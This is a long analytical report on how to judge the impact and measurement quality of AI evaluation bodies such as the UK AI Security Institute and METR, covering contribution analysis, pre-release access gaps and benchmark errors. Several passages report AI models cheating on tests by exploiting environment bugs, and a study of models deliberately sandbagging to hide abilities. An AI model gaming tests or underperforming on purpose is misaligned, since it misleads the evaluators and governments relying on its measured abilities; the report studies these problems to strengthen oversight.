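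Three years later, AISI still has no legal power to make a developer act, but OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed flaws it reported. Apollo's assumption therefore seems too strong for repairs that are cheap and spare the company embarrassment. The assumption matters more when the right response is expensive, such as delaying a flagship model by three months. There is much less public evidence that voluntary testing leads to such decisions.

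A January 2026 report, *Frontier AI Auditing*, focuses more on what a working system of audits would need: high standards, many more auditors, stronger incentives for companies to take part, and better technical methods. It warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar warning. The speaker feared that laws and standards could appear to achieve their goals without changing anyone's behaviour. That would be a failure under "decision changed" in the table, and a count of completed audits would not detect it.

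### Contribution analysis

There are too few leading developers for AISI to measure its impact with a randomised trial, which would be the cleanest method. Such a trial would give AISI's tests to some developers and not others, but developers learn from one another's fixes, and AISI changes its tests with each generation of models. The UK government advises that experiments are more feasible when a programme is stable, its effect is large and quick, and the sample is big enough. For programmes that don't meet these conditions, it suggests methods based on a theory of change, such as contribution analysis.

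John Mayne, a Canadian specialist in public-sector evaluation, developed contribution analysis around the turn of the century. It asks whether a programme made a difference alongside other causes, without trying to calculate how large the difference was. Suppose an evaluation body reports in May that a model's biological safeguards fail, and the developer then delays the release by three weeks. Mayne's six steps would run as follows:

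1. Set out the question of cause. "Did our report contribute to the delay?" is answerable in a way that "Did we make AI safer?" is not.
2. Write the theory of change, with its risks and the rival explanations. The developer may have been waiting for computer chips, or its own testers may have found the same problem.
3. Gather the existing evidence, such as the dated report, the original release plan and the list of changes made during the delay.
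4. Assemble the contribution story and look for its weak points. If the developer changed the date two days before it received the report, the story is in trouble.
5. Seek more evidence where the story is weak, for example by interviewing the manager who decided on the delay.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if serious doubts remain.

A claim of contribution is reasonable if the theory is plausible, the body did the work, the expected steps took place and the reviewer has accounted for other influences. The UK government describes the result as "an evidenced line of reasoning rather than definitive proof". It also warns against using the method when results vary widely, because it works on average effects. This is a problem for safety evaluation, where one finding may lead a company to rebuild its safeguards while the next twenty lead to trivial repairs. A reviewer could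 analyse similar findings in groups and study the most important ones individually with process tracing, which tests a proposed cause against the details of a single case.

Probabilities can make this kind of reasoning more disciplined. Suppose the reviewer starts with even odds that the report contributed to the delay, then obtains minutes of the release meeting that record the report as the reason. The reviewer judges that there was a 60 per cent chance of such minutes existing if the report had contributed and a 10 per cent chance if it had not. The odds become six to one, a probability of about 86 per cent. Next the developer publishes a statement thanking the evaluator. It would probably have done that anyway, so the reviewer puts the chance of such a statement at 90 per cent if the report had contributed and 80 per cent if it had not. The estimate rises only to about 87 per cent.

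Much of the public evidence about AISI's influence on developers comes from company statements. A statement that describes exactly what changed, as OpenAI's did, deserves more weight than one that only thanks AISI. Meeting minutes written before anyone considered publicity would be stronger evidence than either.

### Forty findings

Suppose an evaluation body reports 40 flaws in a model's safeguards, and the developer fixes 30 of them, including 18 it had not known about. Three months later, the body retests those 18 and finds that 12 are still fixed.

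The 40 reports are an output. They show that the body did some work and that its testers could find flaws in this model.

The developer fixed 30 of the 40 reported flaws, but this does not show that the reports prompted the fixes. The ten unfixed flaws also need an explanation, since the developer may have disputed them, accepted the risk or found no way to repair them.

The 18 flaws that the developer did not know about are stronger evidence of the body's impact, although the developer might have found some of them itself a week later. The body may also have contributed to the other 12 fixes. A developer can leave a known flaw unfixed for months until an outside report makes it a priority, and the developer's records might show that this happened.

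The body could run a small experiment to estimate how many flaws the developer would have found unaided. It would use only minor flaws, because it could never justify holding back a serious one. Well before the release, it would choose 20, report ten at random straight away, and hold back the other ten for two weeks. If the developer found four of those ten, the best estimate would be that it finds 40 per cent of such flaws unaided in that time. With only ten flaws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so the body would have to repeat the experiment.

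Twelve flaws are still closed, so their fixes lasted. The fixes for the six that reopened may have been too narrow, or a later update may have undone them. Nobody retested the other 12 fixes, which were for known flaws, so it is uncertain whether they still work.

All four figures are accurate, and the choice between them affects estimates of value for money. If the programme cost £1.2 million, each fix cost £40,000, but each lasting fix of a previously unknown flaw cost £100,000.

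None of the figures measures the reduction in risk. At least 16 of the 40 flaws are open after three months: the ten that the developer left and the six that reopened. An attacker needs only one. Suppose that attackers discover each open flaw within a year with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the 12 untested fixes have held. The chance that they find at least one way in is then:

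| Chance of discovering each flaw | All 40 open | 16 open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 33 per cent | 15 per cent |

The same 24 repairs cut the danger by more than half if the flaws are hard to find, but by less than a fifth if they are easy to find. When flaws are easy to find, repairs achieve little until the developer has repaired nearly all of them. An evaluation body that wants to estimate its impact should therefore record how much skill and time each flaw took to find.

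### What Britain asks of its public programmes

British guidance covers most of what such a study would need. The UK government wants proportionate evaluation of all policies, programmes and projects, to learn from them and to account for public money. It distinguishes process evaluation, which examines delivery, from impact evaluation, which examines what difference the programme made, and value-for-money evaluation, which compares benefits with costs. A full assessment needs all three. If AISI had little impact, for instance, only a process evaluation could show whether its plan was wrong or staff had been unable to carry it out.

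In its first evaluation strategy, AISI's parent department expects evaluation to take roughly 1 to 10 per cent of a programme's budget (DSIT, 2025). For AISI, which has £66 million a year, that would be between £660,000 and £6.6 million. The department also promises to enter all its evaluations in the government's Evaluation Registry. Programmes with a total budget above £40 million that go to its Investment Committee for approval must have a steering group to provide outside challenge. AISI's budget is above that threshold, so the rule would apply if its funding goes through the committee.

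DSIT also admits that its programmes are hard to evaluate. It is difficult to establish what would have happened without them, their benefits can take years to appear, and their links to outcomes are indirect. AISI faces all three difficulties.

No evaluation of AISI itself appears to have been published, and there is no clear public sign that anyone has commissioned one. An internal study could exist, and it should appear in the Evaluation Registry. Searching is harder because AISI uses "evaluation" to mean tests of models. For example, DSIT's contract notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* is for research on AI models, not an assessment of the institute.

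The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, has not filled the gap. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) mentions AISI only in passing, and none of the three studies it announced for the following six months was about AISI. One reason may be AISI's size. The UK Space Agency, which the NAO did examine, spent about ten times AISI's annual budget.

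That examination suggests what auditors might ask of AISI. In 2024 the NAO found that DSIT had not made clear what the Space Agency should deliver and by when, and that the agency lacked adequate arrangements for planning, monitoring and evaluation. Auditors could ask whether ministers have given AISI goals specific enough to judge whether it has met them. The NAO does not question government policy objectives, so a parliamentary select committee would be better placed to ask whether those are the right goals. The Commons Business and Trade Committee has at least taken an interest; its chair, Liam Byrne, received the AISI letter about access to Mythos 5.1.

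### AISI's verdict on itself, and other people's

AISI reviews its own work in public. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models, and described its other work on research and international standards. They called AISI "world leading" but stressed that its tests did not certify models as safe.

A year later Beaumont listed ten achievements. Only two clearly describe changes in what others did: developers fixed flaws, and governments, companies and academics used AISI's testing software. Most of the rest are outputs, such as a trends report, scientific papers, and crisis exercises with national security partners. A few are closer to inputs, including new agreements with developers and a stronger leadership team. The list includes no missed targets or failed projects.

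The two reviews are more informative when read together. In 2024 AISI wanted to test for new threats, and by the end of 2025 it had built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to detect models that hide their abilities. It also wanted to work with more companies, and its agreements now included Cohere. AISI had been working with other countries on specific thresholds for abilities that models should not have without safeguards, but the ten achievements do not include an agreed threshold. Ilott and Leung had also called the government's plan to give AISI a basis in law "a critical step" towards the power and independence it required, but Beaumont does not mention that plan. AISI cannot pass laws, so the omission does not prove that it failed, but a reader judging whether the strategy was on course would want to know what had happened. An annual review could begin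 with the previous year's aims and report on each.

Outsiders have judged AISI against other standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, spoke to dozens of specialists for *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after AISI opened. The report concluded that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. Developers could game the tests, small changes after testing could make the results irrelevant, and testing a general model revealed little about the safety of products built on it. Three of the four major developers had reportedly not given AISI the early access it requested. The report called for AISI to work with industry-specific regulators and to have legal powers to demand access and block unsafe releases.

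Part of this criticism is now out of date, because AISI has since tested dozens of models and gained much deeper access to some of them. The point about legal powers still stands. Better testing also can't resolve a disagreement about goals. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged AISI by whether the public could rely on AI products being safe, but AISI had set out to inform governments and never promised to certify anything. It could therefore achieve its own goal without giving the public the assurance that the critics wanted.

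AISI's goals have also changed. When it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, interpreted AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The change was partial, since AISI's achievements that year still included a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the national institutes as a "bridge" between science and policy, and AISI as the only one with ample resources. A fair review would have to judge AISI's work in each period by its goals at the time, and separately assess whether changing those goals was wise.

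The most favourable outside assessment is Cavanaugh and Camilleri's (2026) *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, which calls AISI "highly effective". It cites the vulnerabilities AISI has found, the safety organisations that use its tools, and its success in attracting technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector. It adds that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, partly in recognition of this success. This is decent evidence of competence and reputation. But hiring good people is an input, and other governments might have copied AISI because they shared its concerns, before it had much of a track record. The article does not show that any of AISI's findings led to a decision that reduced risk.

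Cavanaugh and Camilleri also disagree with AISI about its role. They warn it against becoming a research funder, arguing that its scarce technical staff should concentrate on work only AISI can do. Beaumont counts AISI's investment in the wider research community as an achievement, and notes that its programmes attracted thousands of proposals. The number of proposals measures demand for funding, not impact. Settling the disagreement would require comparing what the funded research changed with what the staff running the programmes could have done by testing models instead.

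### The 2026 interruption of access

AISI's strategy depends on developers choosing to share models early, which became less certain in September 2026. According to Kelly, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked for new models, including these three, to be held back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

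AISI's early testing scheme allowed one or two weeks for a standard round of tests, so a seventeen-day gap could use up all the time available before a release. AISI could test the public versions later, as it does with other published models, but it would lose the chance to influence the launch. It would probably also lose access to the versions without safeguards, which reveal the most about a model's abilities.

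Tracking the share of new models that AISI tested before release would have revealed the problem immediately. Kelly names five models that the two companies released around that time. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance and reportedly did not get the other three. A count of models tested since 2023 would not have revealed the problem, because a cumulative total cannot fall.

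The episode exposed a gap in the usual theory of change. Apollo Research assumed that auditing would be easier if only a handful of organisations could build the most powerful systems, and it expected conflict mainly between auditors and companies. But if most of those companies are in one country, its government can interrupt an evaluator's access to all of them at once, even when the companies are willing to grant it. Britain has no developer of comparable size as an alternative.

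The interruption also provides evidence on "decision changed". Anthropic and OpenAI still launched the three models reported as withheld on 22 September, so AISI's tests were evidently not a condition of release. A reviewer could ask both companies what they did differently without AISI, and ask officials which decisions they had to make with less information. If nobody could name anything, that would suggest pre-release testing matters less than AISI's supporters believe, though finding a flaw in one of the models that AISI usually catches would suggest the opposite. The answers would be useful even though three models are far too few for statistics.

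British diplomacy may not have caused the return of access. The reported request was only to wait until American reviews had finished, so access might have returned after 17 days whatever Britain did. AI minister Kanishka Narayan attributed his confidence about future testing to conversations with the American government, but he also told reporters that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

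Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest that AISI help British AI testing firms become trusted suppliers, partly by developing its software, Inspect, into an industry standard. They also want it to do more research on neglected problems, such as tracing the actions of AI agents. These proposals would give AISI useful work during another interruption in access. But ministers would not learn from this work what the newest American model can do, and supporting British firms in this way would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. If AISI adopts the proposals, it should say that its goals have changed, or later reviewers may count growth in the testing industry as success at informing government.

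### Are impact studies practical under secrecy and time pressure?

An evaluation body could object that it cannot realistically do any of this. Its most important findings are confidential, and developers hold the records that would show why they acted. Models change so quickly that a two-year study would describe tests that nobody runs any more. Documenting their influence would also take staff away from testing, often in the last days before a release. These points all have some merit, and outsiders have even less evidence about CAISI, which no longer publishes its research.

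The objection about speed is the weaker one. Models may change every few months, but how developers handle reports and ministers use briefings probably changes more slowly, so lessons about those links should last. Evidence can also come before a final report. According to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the aim of the new guidance is to move from "measuring what happened" to learning how to improve "in real-time". AISI could do this by keeping a short record of each serious finding: when staff reported it, who received it, whether it was new to them, what they did, and whether the fix survived a retest. Writing this down at the time takes minutes, while reconstructing it two years later, after people have changed jobs, could take weeks.

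Secrecy limits what a body can publish more than what it can study. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the records and release only their conclusions and summary figures, such as the share of serious findings that changed a decision, though readers would still have to trust the reviewers. Even summary figures may be too sensitive to publish for findings that go to intelligence agencies, so the public may never learn whether that part of AISI's work has any effect.

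Ensuring that developers answer honestly is harder. To look competent, a company might claim that it already knew about a flaw, or it might deny knowing about it to gain AISI's goodwill. Either could distort the figure of 18 in the invented example. One remedy would be for the developer to give the evaluator a cryptographic hash of its list of known flaws before opening the report. The hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the list but no longer matches if anyone edits it. In a dispute, a cleared reviewer could check the list against the hash and see what the company had known.

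## Checking whether the measurements are right

Every later step in an evaluation body's theory of change depends on its findings being correct. A false alarm can delay a harmless model, and a mistaken all-clear can persuade ministers that a dangerous model is safe. A body can look for these errors by repeating its tests, inspecting its tasks, reading the records of what the model did and asking someone else to redo the analysis.

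METR's best-known measurement, the "time horizon", is a useful example because METR has published several of its own errors. A model's time horizon is the length of software task at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it by giving each model a large set of tasks, from a few seconds long to more than 20 hours.

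### Repeated runs

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. METR therefore typically runs a model on each task eight times. Repetition shows how reliable a score is on those tasks, but not how the model would have done on different ones.

If a model solves half of 100 unrelated tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. (If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true success rate.) But if the 100 tasks are really 20 groups of five near-copies, they count as something closer to 20 tasks. The interval then widens to between 28 and 72 per cent, and running every task eight times barely narrows it.

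METR's tasks come in about 80 families, so it allows for this problem. It draws thousands of random samples from its own results, first of families, then of tasks and then of attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

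The interval is so wide mainly because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Its longest tasks take humans less than 30 hours. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the top of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest. By its February progress report, METR already considered the larger set nearly saturated.

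A confidence interval covers only the sources of error that the evaluators included in the calculation. METR's interval covers chance variation and the choice of tasks, but not mistakes in the human completion times or a badly chosen statistical curve.

### Tasks that nobody could pass

A model can fail a task because the instructions are unclear or the answer key is wrong. To catch these errors, evaluators can ask a human expert to solve the task from the same instructions, then run the scoring software on a correct answer and an empty one. They should also closely check any task that every model fails, or that weak models pass and strong ones fail.

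In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third in total. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. METR also added 73 tasks. The revision raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. This made progress since 2023 look faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

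METR attributed this to the new tasks probably having a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It could detect the effect because it ran old models on the new tasks. An evaluator that changed its tasks and tested only new models could easily mistake the effect of the new tasks for progress in the models.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had worse flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it from unpublished problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a new version on 12 June, after human reviewers had checked the findings, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Of the 350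 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score by a similar proportion. For a safety evaluator, though, the score often matters more than the ranking. Suppose a third of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities are impossible to pass, and the evaluator treats 60 per cent as the danger threshold. A model that can do 80 per cent of the remaining tasks will score only 53 per cent overall, and the evaluator will report that it is below the threshold.

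### Reading the transcripts

Reviewers need the transcript to see how a model got its score. The transcript records the model's messages and commands, and sometimes its reasoning. Reviewers look for failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a broken tool or a refusal, and for successes that do not demonstrate that ability.

In June 2026 METR found so many unearned successes in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

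| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. Counting them as successes mixes the ability to write software with the ability to exploit a faulty test.

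METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. To get a better measurement, METR would have had to repair the exploited tasks and run them again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so an evaluation body could vary the wording to see whether the rate changes.

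In July 2026, AISI published its own analysis of cheating in cyber tests. Cheating is harder to define in these tests because evaluators ask the model to break into something. A model that reaches its target by an unplanned route may have shown the skill that worries them, or it may have used a flaw that exists only in the simulation, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range. Reviewers can sort these cases by asking whether a real target could plausibly have the same weakness, then count the two kinds of success separately and publish both totals.

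### Whether the model did its best

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. Evaluators can try to tell which by giving the model better tools, more time and more attempts until its score stops rising. If the success rate rises from 30 to 42 to 50 per cent with each quadrupling of the budget, they have not found the limit and should report 50 per cent as a minimum. A score that levels off is stronger evidence that they have found the limit, although a different scaffold might raise it again.

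When METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect, it compared scaffolds by running five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. These gaps were well within the confidence intervals. However, when METR compared the scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On the revised tasks, the three models METR tested had nearly the same horizons with both.

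The choice of scaffold therefore made little difference to METR's overall results. But a scaffold that works better for one model may not work better for another, so a body should try more than one on any model whose result could change a decision. It can also compare its scores with the developer's. If the developer scored much higher with the same model on the same tasks, the body's elicitation was inadequate.

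More time and better tools may not help if the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI and its partners studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Further training on a correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden abilities, so evaluators have a strong reason to ask developers for permission to fine-tune.

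### Planting flaws

The sandbagging study is an example of seeding: someone plants a known flaw and checks whether the evaluators find it. Seeding measures sensitivity directly.

Suppose colleagues plant 30 flaws in copies of a model's safeguards and the test team finds them all. The team's miss rate may still be above zero. If it misses each flaw with probability q, independently of the others, it finds all 30 with probability (1 − q)^30, which is 5 per cent when q is about 0.095. A higher miss rate would produce a perfect result less than one time in 20, so the body can say with 95 per cent confidence that the team misses no more than about 10 per cent of such flaws.

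If the team catches every planted flaw, dividing three by the number of flaws gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on its miss rate. Bounding the miss rate at 5 per cent takes 59 planted flaws without a miss, and 1 per cent takes 299. If the team misses one of the 30, the upper limit rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. If reviewers read 30 randomly chosen successful attempts and find no cheating, up to about 10 per cent of all the successes could still involve cheating.

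The testers should not know which systems contain planted flaws, so someone outside the test team should keep the list. Some systems should have no planted flaw, so that the body can also estimate its false-alarm rate. Planting flaws in a commercial safeguard would require the developer's help, but a body could practise on models that anyone can download and modify.

The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Colleagues will tend to plant flaws they already understand, and the testers probably understand them too. A team could find all 30 planted flaws and still miss a type of attack that no one at the evaluation body has thought of.

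### Comparing what two teams find

Capture–recapture can estimate how many flaws were missed, and it doesn't require planting any. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have adapted it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. AI evaluation bodies would be borrowing the method, but any body with enough staff for two separate teams could try it.

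Suppose two teams test the same model without communicating. Team 1 finds 20 flaws, Team 2 finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team 1 caught 10 of the 15 flaws that Team 2 found, so its sensitivity seems to be about two thirds. If 20 flaws are two thirds of the total, there are about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about five that neither found. That estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a standard approximation gives a range of zero to about 11.

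The calculation assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Real teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 60 flaws, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones.

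| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really present | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by each team, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30 flaws, half the true number. The teams would report that about three flaws remained unseen when 33 did. If neither team could find the hard flaws, the estimate would not include them.

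The body can reduce this error by choosing teams with different training and tools, and by estimating easy and hard flaws separately. It also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, because counting matching reports as different flaws shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Since shared blind spots are so common, the method is safest used as a warning, where a high estimate of remaining flaws is a good reason to keep testing. A low estimate is only a weak reason to stop.

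### Redoing the analysis

Even a sound test can produce a wrong number if the statistics are wrong. METR calculates the probability that a model completes a task with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is one half. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the model's results.

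Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of METR's tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so METR overestimated the horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, as METR explained in a post later that month.

The post also tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made. These had the largest effects on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 12 hours was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure:

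- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about seven hours. This raised the suspicion that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic denied training on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce it by 25 to 40 per cent. The longest tasks in the set are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length.
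- Changing the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes reduced it from 12 hours to nine.

In the last of these, METR made the model's results strictly better, and the model's estimated horizon fell. With no failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50 per cent success at a shorter task length. This is an odd property for a measure of ability, and a reader who saw only the headline figure would not know about it.

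Most of the alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models, but the new estimates stayed within the published intervals. METR still regarded the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

METR links to its code and raw data from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so outsiders can repeat this work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's graph.

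*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), re-examined the human times. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's correction for errors in the times lowers them, so it is uncertain whether the published horizons are too long or too short. The rate of progress was more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis also needs checking, because AI wrote nearly all of its code.

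ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Outsiders can check far less of METR's review of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second analyst is most useful.

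Anyone who reanalyses METR's data still relies on METR's tasks. To find faults in those tasks, another body would have to run its own test on the same model, and the two tests might well give different results.

### What the number means outside the test

A test can give reliable, correctly calculated results and still not measure what readers think it does. In a January 2026 METR note, a researcher who helped lead METR's original paper on time horizons warned that many people overstate how precise time horizons are and misunderstand what they mean. A 12-hour horizon refers to how much human labour the task would have taken, not how long a model can work alone.

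Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further and criticises the tasks as contrived and the sample of humans as small, biased and drawn from METR's peers. Either fault could make the time horizon a poor guide to what a model can do in an ordinary job. The best check is to compare the horizon with results from real work.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that by October its AI agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35 per cent. The agents' horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about four hours, even though METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's measure greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice.

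Naam is right that the gap is large, but the two sets of hours may not be comparable. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code might need two hours for a job that would take an outsider a whole day, and METR's human testers may have been more like the outsider. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates, for tasks its staff chose to give to agents. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs finished models, and a single horizon for "research" doesn't show that variation, whoever calculates it.

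METR has since tried to make its tasks more realistic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and acknowledged in the full title that the capabilities were "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful.

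Tasks like this are probably closer to real research, but scoring them is less reliable because experts can disagree about whether a design is useful. METR's staff also have their own views of what a good evaluation looks like. A body that uses such tasks should have at least two people mark each answer without knowing whether a human or a model wrote it, and publish how often the markers agreed.

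Validity is even harder to check for dangerous abilities. OpenAI can compare a coding benchmark with its employees' daily work, but no evaluator can let a model help with a real biological attack to see whether the test predicted the outcome. Evaluators have to rely on experts to judge how closely the test tasks match the steps in the risk model, and on substitutes such as harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

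### Reporting standards

Readers can apply few of these checks unless the evaluator reports enough detail. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, initially for chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows STREAM explains how a test relates to a specific threat, how the evaluators built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any humans performed, and how the results affected the conclusions. The standard includes a three-page template and is mainly for developers' reports on their own models, but an evaluation body could use it with few changes.

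METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does well on several of these points. It lists the versions of the model that METR received, gives an interval for two of its three estimates, explains how each estimate treats cheating, and states that METR's conclusion rests partly on other evidence. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its standard method, the result would have looked much more certain than it was.

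*BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 recommended practices. Most did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate. These problems are among the easiest to fix, so the low compliance suggests that benchmark developers had little incentive to fix them. Funders and governments could change that by refusing to rely on results from benchmarks that don't do both.

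A checklist can show that an evaluator disclosed its methods, but not that it applied them correctly. FrontierMath's designers could have truthfully reported that expert mathematicians had vetted every problem, and that would have satisfied a checklist. Finding the errors required a review of the problems themselves.

### What corrections reveal about a body

Epoch AI and METR both had to correct important results in 2026. The number of corrections can't show whether they are careless or unusually good at finding mistakes. Similarly, a body that never publishes a correction may have made no errors, or may never have checked.

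METR's statistical mistake was in its calculations for about a year, but it changed recent time-horizon estimates by at most 20 per cent, and their uncertainty intervals already allowed for errors of a factor of two or more. METR explained the mistake, then looked for others and published what it found, including results that made its most famous graph look less certain. This is good quality control, although a more thorough review before publication might have caught the mistake.

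The FrontierMath errors are harder to excuse. They affected 42 per cent of the problems, and the corrected version came more than 15 months after the first 300 problems were finished. During that time people compared models and judged progress using scores that were too low. Epoch deserves credit for running the review and announcing the errors a month before it had a fix, but its original vetting failed.

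No calculation can correct the shortage of long tasks. METR acknowledged the shortage, but models improved faster than it could write and time new tasks. Spending more on long tasks earlier might have helped. A reviewer should treat this as a question about METR's planning and resources rather than its statistics.

An evaluation body could make such judgements easier by keeping a public log of its corrections. Each entry would record who found the error, how long it went unnoticed, how much it changed the result, and whether anyone had acted on the wrong figure. If outsiders find most of the errors, the body's internal checks are too weak. If the same kind of error keeps happening, the body is correcting individual results without fixing the cause.

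## Comparing evaluators by giving them the same test

A log of corrections contains only the errors that someone noticed. Suppose an evaluation body's software has always cut off long answers before the model reached its conclusion. The body's scores will be too low but consistent from month to month, so its staff will have no reason to doubt them. A second body without the fault would get a higher score for the same model on the same test, and the gap would give both bodies a reason to investigate.

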